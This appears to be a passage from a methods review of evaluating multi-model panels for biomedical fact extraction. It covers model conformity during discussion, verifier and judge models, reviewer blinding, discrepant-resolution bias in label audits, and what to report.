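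In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of the same small model answer questions and then revise their answers over three rounds, with each copy seeing either the others' responses or only its own. Compared with a majority vote on the first answers, discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the three models tested and by less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than when the copies revised alone.

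A model's written reasons for changing its answer are a weak safeguard. Batra and colleagues interrupted models right after they had read the other responses, before they wrote any reasoning. In 65% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during discussion, its answer at that point already matched the new one, compared with 22% when it revised alone. Much of the reasoning therefore seems to have been written after the answer was decided.

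Disagreement can disappear very quickly. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different providers judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. On the 291 pieces that every model judged in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after the models saw each other's verdicts and reasons once, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. At least one model had dissented on two-thirds of the panel's errors before the discussion, but none did by the third round.

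Shu also tested what caused the rise in unanimity. Showing the models random verdicts with standard justifications reproduced 69% of the rise, and asking them to look again without seeing any other verdicts reproduced 80%. Just asking the models to reconsider can therefore remove disagreements that would have exposed errors. Shu advises running any outside check before the models reconsider.

Mutual review can still be useful. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when another model had the right answer, more switches corrected an error than introduced one. The prostate cancer test met this condition on most disputed fields, which may be why accuracy rose. On difficult arithmetic problems in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), however, a Ministral model that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after seeing other models' work. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy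 on professional medicine questions stayed at about 80% through five rounds of discussion.

Answers that the models agree on only after review need their own confidence tier. In the prostate cancer test, original and later agreements both had two votes, but 94% of the original agreements were right, compared with 76% of the later ones. There were only 25 later agreements, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%. Storing the first answers separately from the revised ones lets a project measure the accuracy of each group.

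### Asking a further model to decide

Having a model review only the disputed cases costs much less than having it review every case. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), two models tagged the methodological concerns raised in research papers. They assigned the same tags to 217 papers, and GPT-6 Astra checked the conflicting tags for the other 40 against the papers.

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used a third model to settle 1,545 labels on which two others disagreed. As a safeguard, a "yes" counted only if it came with an exact quotation from the study, and this rule changed 347 decisions to "no". For biomedical extraction, it might be better to send such cases to a person, since a missing quotation does not prove that the fact is wrong.

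The most direct evidence on how accurate a model is as a judge comes from PubMed abstracts. Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge 51 extracted relations, of which experts had accepted 48. It rejected all three wrong relations but also 18 of the 48 correct ones, so deleting everything it rejected would have removed six correct relations for every wrong one. It would be reasonable to use this judge's rejections to select relations for human review, but not to delete them automatically. All 30 relations it accepted were correct, though this is weak evidence of its accuracy because nearly all the relations were correct to begin with. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the four extractors, so it was not an independent judge.

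The form of the question also affects a model's answer. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025) gives an example from BC5CDR in which an extractor linked two drugs to six side effects each. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, counted six relations instead of 12. Asking about one relation at a time avoids this kind of mistake.

The adjudicating model should not know which model gave which answer, or how many votes each answer received. When Batra and colleagues told models that a message came from a source with a good track record, it influenced them more. The same text also influenced a model differently when it was attributed to that model rather than to another one. Further precautions are to randomize the order of the answers and to include a "neither" option, since both may be wrong.

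### A verifier that can only reject

A checking model can also judge one candidate at a time instead of choosing between answers. *ANCHOR-RE* (Ming, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for relations between two entities in a sentence. One model proposes a relation or "none", using similar labelled sentences and entries from a medical database. The same model or another one then checks each proposed relation and can only keep or reject it.

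The verifier works from a list of rules about typical false relations, which a model writes from mistakes made on training sentences. One sentence linked olanzapine, an antipsychotic, to more people stopping treatment because of weight gain. The extracting model returned "olanzapine causes weight gain", which is medically plausible, but the annotators had marked no relation. The verifier is told to reject a relation only if it cannot quote strong support from the sentence and at least one rule clearly applies.

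Ming and colleagues tested different pairs of models on SemRepGS, a set of labelled sentences from the biomedical literature. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Extracting model | Verifier | False relations removed | True relations removed | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | 130 | 40 | 0.662 → 0.676 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-32B | 170 | 110 | 0.662 → 0.646 |
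| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 50 | 20 | 0.575 → 0.577 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini | 210 | 30 | 0.575 → 0.605 |

GPT-5 mini was the better verifier for both extracting models. Qwen3 rejected so many of GPT-5 mini's correct relations that the final result was worse than without verification. Using a different model as verifier therefore does not guarantee a better result, and a weak model should not be able to overrule a stronger one.

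Retrieved labelled sentences helped more than database entries. They raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 0.654 to 0.672 before any verification, while database entries alone raised it only to 0.655. Only about 7% of the entity pairs had a direct relation in the database. The entries could also mislead the model. F1 fell to 0.643 when Ming and colleagues replaced the relations in the entries with wrong ones.

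Verification had a larger effect on a corpus of drug interactions, where it raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.881. That score also gives credit for correctly finding no interaction, which was the right answer for 83% of the pairs. The researchers then ran the system on the titles and abstracts of 100 articles from 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. One researcher checked 500 of the extracted relations and found that 69% were correct after verification, so passing a verifier of this kind should not be enough to put a relation in the top tier.

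In all these tests, the verifier checked every relation from a single extractor. A panel could instead use the verifier only for relations with few votes, so that it wouldn't wrongly reject those the models agreed on. The verifier's error rates would need to be measured again, because disputed relations are probably harder to judge.

### Correct facts that only one model found

Facts that only one model extracts can be mostly wrong or mostly right. Only about a quarter were right in Cao and colleagues' test on entities. Most were probably right in Xie and colleagues' study, where they made up between 66% and 75% of each model's relations. Discarding all such facts would be reasonable for the entities but would lose most of the correct relations. Checking a random sample shows how many are right. The sample should be split by model, because one model's single-vote facts may be far more reliable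 than another's.

When only some models extract a relation, the others can answer a direct question about it, such as "Does this abstract report that valproic acid causes pancreatitis?" This helps show whether a model missed the relation or would reject it. The question should not mention that another model found the relation and should allow the answer "not reported".

Suppose 600 of 1,000 single-vote facts are right, and a second model confirms 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It confirms 620 facts, of which 540 (87%) are right. Of the 380 it rejects, only 60 (16%) are right. If it instead confirms half of the wrong facts because it misreads the same sentences, accuracy among the confirmed facts falls to 73%.

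Models tend to confirm a relation when asked about it specifically, so the share of wrong facts they confirm needs measuring. One way is to mix in false relations, made by replacing the drug in a real relation with another drug from the same abstract. These are probably easier to reject than real extraction errors, which would make the measured share too low. A smaller set of real errors labelled by people gives a less biased estimate. A "yes" is also weaker evidence than a second extractor finding the fact unaided, because the question supplies the fact. Confirmed facts therefore need their own tier.

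Support from a database such as STRING can help justify accepting a fact that only one model extracted, but a lack of support is no reason to reject the fact, since the database may not yet include new findings.

### Ordering the review queue

Reviewers' time does most good where reading is likely to change the database and where a mistake would matter. A simple way to rank the queue is

priority = chance that review changes the result × harm of the error / minutes needed

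The chance that a check changes the database depends on whether the item would be included or left out without one. Suppose a disputed side effect would be left out but has a 60% chance of being right. If missing it counts as 1 unit of harm and the check takes one minute, its priority is 0.6 × 1 / 1 = 0.6. A disputed dose would be included but has a 30% chance of being wrong. With a harm of 5 and a two-minute check, its priority is 0.3 × 5 / 2 = 0.75, so it is checked first. A single-vote fact with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 and is checked last.

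Accuracy measured at each agreement count gives these chances. Without it, close votes are a sensible place to start. When Shu's seven models split four to three on a piece of code, the majority was right 65% of the time, compared with 86% for all other votes. Failed outputs are also worth checking early, because in the same study, 31% of the pieces for which a model later returned no readable verdict had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 4% of the rest.

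Grouping the disputed facts from each abstract saves reviewers time. In the review of student feedback research, the two models agreed on 90.5% of judgements across 38 questions, but they disagreed at least once on 405 of the 429 studies. With results like these, reviewers have to open almost every document but can skip most of its fields.

A queue made up only of disagreements leaves out errors that nobody noticed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of finding false statements in medical text, gathered 834 sections for expert review. Human annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and a language model alone had flagged another 389. But 35 sections contained planted errors that both the annotators and the model had missed. Planting a few known errors in an extraction queue also shows how carefully the reviewers are reading, and the errors can be removed afterwards.

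### Showing the evidence without steering the reviewer

A reviewer who sees that four of five models chose an answer may simply accept it, in which case the review adds little independent evidence. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for choosing studies for systematic reviews that is designed to avoid this problem. When reviewers read a full article, the tool by default highlights the passages that a model cited, all in the same colour. It hides the model's decision and whether each passage counts for or against including the study until the team turns blinding off. The design is sensible, but the researchers have not yet tested the accuracy of this stage.

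A similar screen for extraction could show the question and the whole abstract, because a limiting condition, such as "only in patients with aura", may be in a sentence that no extractor quoted. The screen would highlight every extractor's supporting quotation in the same way. The reviewer would enter an answer before seeing the candidate answers, and the software would store both this answer and any later change.

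Choosing between the models' answers is faster for a reviewer than answering from scratch, and may be good enough for low-risk fields if the answers appear in random order without model names or vote counts. The reviewer also needs the options "neither" and "not reported". In the prostate cancer test, both models' original answers were wrong for roughly one in eleven disputed responses.

In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, two senior oncologists, blinded to the source of each answer, reviewed the cases where the best model and the human labels differed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), by contrast, two reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons. If the reviewers could not agree, a majority vote that included the models' own labels decided the case. The models could affect the result both by influencing the reviewers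 and by voting.

Reviewers also need written rules. In a study by Xie and colleagues, two experts who judged the same 51 relations at first agreed on only 55%, mainly because one was stricter. When they judged them again with a written guide, they agreed on 92%, and then on 94 of 100 new relations. Under the guide, they judged only whether the cited sentence supported the relation. A guide for disputed facts could also specify whether "associated with" is enough to support *causes*, and what to do when a condition is missing.

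The record should keep both the models' original votes and the reviewer's decision. Kataoka and colleagues' tool, for example, stores the decision that settles a conflict as a separate entry. If corrections overwrote the models' answers, nobody could later work out how accurate the answers were at each level of agreement.

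## Testing the results against human annotations

In a final test, the pipeline runs on labelled abstracts that were not used to build it, with its prompts, models, matching rules and threshold fixed. The human labels also contain errors, which affect the score.

*Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found typical error rates of 15% to over 40% when one person extracts data for a systematic review. A second person lowers the rate but doesn't eliminate errors. This evidence is indirect, since systematic reviewers usually work from full articles. The paper's researchers also corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited in their own study, mostly because people had understood the category differently.

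Wrong labels can raise or lower a score. If 4% of the labels are wrong, an extractor that makes no mistakes scores 96%, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators scores 100%.

### Revising the labels with the models' help

Courvoisier and colleagues used their eight models to look for errors in the labels of their 1,020 trial abstracts. Two people had labelled each abstract independently, and a third had settled their disagreements. When at least four models gave the same answer and it differed from the human label, a fourth reviewer checked the abstract and could read the models' explanations.

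| | Drug or not | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Labels rechecked | 88 | 45 |
| Changed to the models' answer | 38 | 18 |
| Human label kept | 50 | 27 |
| Accuracy of the original labels, scored against the revised ones | 96.3% | 98.3% |

The first two reviewers had disagreed about most of the rechecked labels, so the models were good at identifying doubtful cases. The models were most useful where an abstract gave only the size of each treatment group. Single reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate on those abstracts than on the rest, because they had to add up the group sizes, while single models were only 3 to 6 points less accurate.

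The changes to the drug labels look different, because 37 of the 38 went from "drug" to "not a drug". Correcting random errors would probably have changed labels in both directions. So the reviewers and the models may have defined "drug" differently, in which case the revision partly replaced one definition with another.

### Errors that the recheck could not find

Courvoisier and colleagues scored every model and panel against the revised labels. This probably makes the models look better than they are, because nobody rechecked labels unless the models disagreed with them. Where the models and the original reviewers made the same mistake, the models' answer still counts as correct.

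Medical testing has the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls the practice discrepant resolution and advises against it. In its example, 220 people take a new test and an imperfect older one. The results agree for 211 people and differ for nine. A definitive test supports the new test for eight of those nine. After those eight older results are corrected, the new test appears to have detected 45 of 46 people with the disease, or 98%. Giving everyone the definitive test shows that the new test detected only 44 of 51, or 86%, mostly because both tests had missed the same six people.

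Corrections of this kind can only raise agreement, because they apply only to cases where the two methods disagree. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would raise it. On the drug question, tossing a coin would have changed about 44 of the 88 labels in the models' favour, compared with the 38 that the reviewer changed. The reviewer was presumably not guessing, but the models' higher scores on the revised labels do not show that the revisions were right.

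The size of the bias is unknown. If 1% of the 932 unchecked labels on the drug question were wrong and the models had made the same mistakes, about nine wrong answers would count as right. The rule that required four of five models to agree would then have an error rate of about 3.2% instead of the reported 2.2%.

Courvoisier and colleagues also conclude that panels can be more accurate than the original human labels. The 97.8% accuracy for that four-of-five rule covers only the 87% of abstracts the panel answered, while the 96.3% for the human labels covers all of them, including the hard ones. In both tasks, when at least half the models contradicted a human label, the fourth reviewer kept the label more than half the time.

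Correcting a wrong label is still sensible. Romanov and colleagues used the models' answers to find errors in their reference data, and *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports updating the human data in the same way. The bias comes from scoring the models against the selectively corrected labels. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, avoids this bias by reporting the investigation of discrepancies separately and leaving the performance figures unchanged.

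### A fairer audit

An unbiased estimate requires rechecking some of the cases on which the panel and the annotators agreed. The FDA suggests rechecking either a random sample of all cases, or every disagreement plus a random sample of the agreements.

In an invented example of the second design, a panel answers a question about 1,000 labelled abstracts. Its answer matches the human label on 900 and differs on 100.

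| | Abstracts | Rechecked | Panel right | Label right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel and label agree | 900 | 300 | 294 | 294 | 6 |
| Panel and label differ | 100 | 100 | 40 | 55 | 5 |

Each rechecked agreement represents three abstracts, so the six shared errors become 18. The panel is therefore right on about 882 + 40 = 922 abstracts, or 92.2%, and the labels are right on 93.7%. Rechecking only the disagreements would have overestimated accuracy, giving 94.0% for the panel and 95.5% for the labels. Pooling the 400 rechecked abstracts without weighting them would underestimate the panel's accuracy at 83.5%, because disagreements are heavily overrepresented among them.

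The estimate is still rough. Six errors in a sample of 300 agreements are consistent with about 9 to 35 shared errors among all 900, which puts the panel's accuracy between 90.5% and 93.1%. A larger sample would narrow this range.

Reviewers should see only the abstract and the question, with agreements and disagreements mixed in random order. If they know an abstract is in the audit because several models' answers differed from its label, they have a reason to change the label before they start reading.

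Experiments outside data extraction show that suggestions can strongly affect human annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes of conversation excerpts, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but they did not work faster. The models' measured performance rose significantly when they were scored against labels made with this help. These labels were subjective, and suggestions have less room to influence how people record a fact such as a trial's sample size.

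Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Among the very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators recorded their own judgements before they saw the model's. An extraction audit that uses this procedure should base its main result on these initial judgements.

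For a small test set, rechecking every item may be simpler than sampling. Sanlier and colleagues rechecked all 2,002 items in their study of full articles. Two researchers independently recoded each item from the original papers, and a third resolved the remaining differences.

When the task is to list entities or relations, the audit also needs some abstracts that a reviewer annotates from scratch. Checking existing labels and candidates cannot reveal a fact that both the annotators and the models missed.

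### Evaluation without human labels

Some projects try to avoid human labels altogether. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* is one example, though its evidence is indirect because it used 40 cancer reports rather than abstracts. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts, and the system accepted those that at least two of three models (Gemini itself, GPT-4o and Grok 3) validated. The evaluation relied on the same three models and put factual accuracy at 98–100% for Gemini, 94–96% for Grok and 85–92% for GPT-4o.

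Other figures in the same paper are very different. A program that compared the extracted attributes with the wording of the reports counted only about 73% as correct, which may be too low because such a program can miss valid paraphrases. Another table lists 97.5% of attributes as correct for Gemini but 18% for GPT-4o. The expert annotations that came with the 40 reports could help show which figures to believe, but the researchers appear to have used them only to check the models' suggestions for filling gaps. Between 55% and 68% of those suggestions matched.

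Scoring extracted facts by model agreement is circular if agreement was also used to select them. If each accepted fact needed approval from at least two of three models, the average approval rate among accepted facts is at least two-thirds, even if all of them are false. If all three models had to approve, the rate is 100%. The score results from the selection rule and adds no new evidence about the text. The FDA similarly warns about comparing a test with a procedure that uses the test's own result.

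Judging the results with a model that took no part in the selection is less circular, but that model may share the panel's errors. Statistical methods that estimate accuracy from the votes alone, such as Dawid and Skene's, can't replace human labels either. According to the FDA, different versions of these methods can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates, so it recommends reporting results from several versions. The cancer study concludes that expert review is still essential for ambiguous facts.

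### Comparing the panel with a trained program

The test should compare the panel with the best single model and, where one exists, a program trained for the task, because a panel may not be worth running if something simpler does as well. Cao and colleagues ran the entity-finding program BERN2 on the same documents as their eight language models.

| Corpus | BERN2's F1 | Mentions found by any of the eight models | Found by BERN2 | Found by either |
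|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 0.820 | 91.5% | 83.4% | 93.9% |
| NCBI Disease | 0.872 | 90.9% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| BC2GM | 0.866 | 78.5% | 87.4% | 93.6% |
| JNLPBA | 0.603 | 91.8% | 74.4% | 93.0% |

BERN2's F1 was 0.825 on the first three corpora combined. JNLPBA is a poor test of BERN2, which puts genes and proteins in one category. Even with JNLPBA included, the published figures imply an F1 of about 0.80, matching GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models. If BERN2 or the language models were trained on some of the test documents, their scores would be too high.

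BERN2 found more of the genes in BC2GM than all eight language models combined. The table counts a mention as found if its name appears anywhere in the output for that document. Under a stricter count, which also requires repeated mentions to appear often enough, the eight models together found 85.6% of mentions in the test documents, and adding BERN2 raised this to 90.1%.

The next table compares four ways of using these sources on the test documents.

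| Method | Accepted | Wrong | Precision | Share of mentions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of the eight models | 2,587 | 797 | 69% | 74% |
| Everything from BERN2 | 2,199 | 427 | 81% | 74% |
| Eight models with a trained scorer | 1,340 | 82 | 94% | 52% |
| Eight models and BERN2 with a trained scorer | 1,847 | 131 | 93% | 71% |

BERN2 found as many mentions as the two-vote rule with about half as many errors, so running one small program worked better here than counting votes among eight language models. Combining the panel with BERN2 and a trained scorer removed more than two-thirds of BERN2's errors and lost few mentions.

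This comparison applies only to the entity types that BERN2 recognises. BERN2 does not extract relations or sample sizes, so for those the best single language model is often the more realistic alternative.

### Cost and retesting

Every added model has to read every abstract, but small models can run on cheap hardware. The small models used by Courvoisier and colleagues took 2 to 5 seconds per abstract and used 16 to 23 GB of graphics memory. The two large models in the study took about 9 seconds and used 145 GB. Five small models could process all 1,020 abstracts in under seven hours, compared with about two and a half for one large model on much more expensive equipment. At the same speed, the five small models could take nearly eight years to process the 10 million abstracts in MedKGent on a single graphics card. A project of that size would need many cards or software that processes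 abstracts in batches.

The four-of-five rule left the drug question unanswered for about 134 of every 1,000 abstracts. At two minutes each, a person would need about four and a half hours to read them.

Removing each model in turn shows whether the panel needs all of them. When Cao and colleagues did this, their scorer ranked a right candidate above a wrong one in 90% to 91% of comparisons, whichever model was missing. However, leaving out GPT-5.5 reduced the number of candidates by about 10%, so the number of candidates matters as well as their ranking when deciding whether a model is needed.

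Cao and colleagues advise validating again after any change to the models, prompts, output format, annotation rules or mix of entity types. Even changing the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words can affect accuracy. When Courvoisier and colleagues varied these settings for Qwen 2.5 7B, its accuracy on the number of patients ranged from 92.8% to 96.1%.

The simplest way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same labelled abstracts and count the answers that change. Suppose the new version corrects 18 of 500 fields but gets nine wrong that the old version got right. That is a net gain of nine fields, but if the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. The errors that the models share also need to be recounted.

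If a team keeps adjusting its prompts to the same labelled abstracts, the score gradually stops predicting performance on new ones. Adding some newly labelled abstracts to each test guards against this. Companies can change a hosted model without much notice, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. Running the models on a small fixed set of abstracts every month would reveal many such changes, even without labels. A sudden rise in disagreements is a reason to run the full test, although a steady rate doesn't prove that accuracy hasn't fallen.

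The panel should also be tested again before it is used on a different collection. In the FDA's example, the new test detected 91% of the people who were positive on the older test when 23% of the group had the disease, but only 77% when 7% had it, even though neither test had changed. Similarly, a panel tested on abstracts in which drug side effects are common may have much lower precision where they are rare.

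### What to report

Readers need the following details to judge a result or compare it with another:

- The matching rule, including how it treats synonyms, boundaries and the direction of relations.
- The threshold, the number of models in the panel, and whether the team fixed both before the test.
- Coverage, with the number of unanswered items. Accuracy should appear twice, once for the answered items and once with blanks counted as wrong.
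- Precision and recall for each entity type, relation type or field. One of the FDA's examples has 96.5% agreement overall but only 67.8% on positive cases.
- The error rate among unanimous answers, measured by blind review.
- Sample sizes, as counts next to every percentage (490/500 as well as 98%), with 95% intervals and the number of abstracts that the facts came from.
- Exact model versions, dates of use, prompts and settings, and how many outputs failed.
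- Who made the reference standard, how often they agreed, and what they could see when they made or revised it. If the labels changed during the evaluation, the report should give the scores against the original labels too.
- The results and costs of the best single model and any trained program on the same texts.
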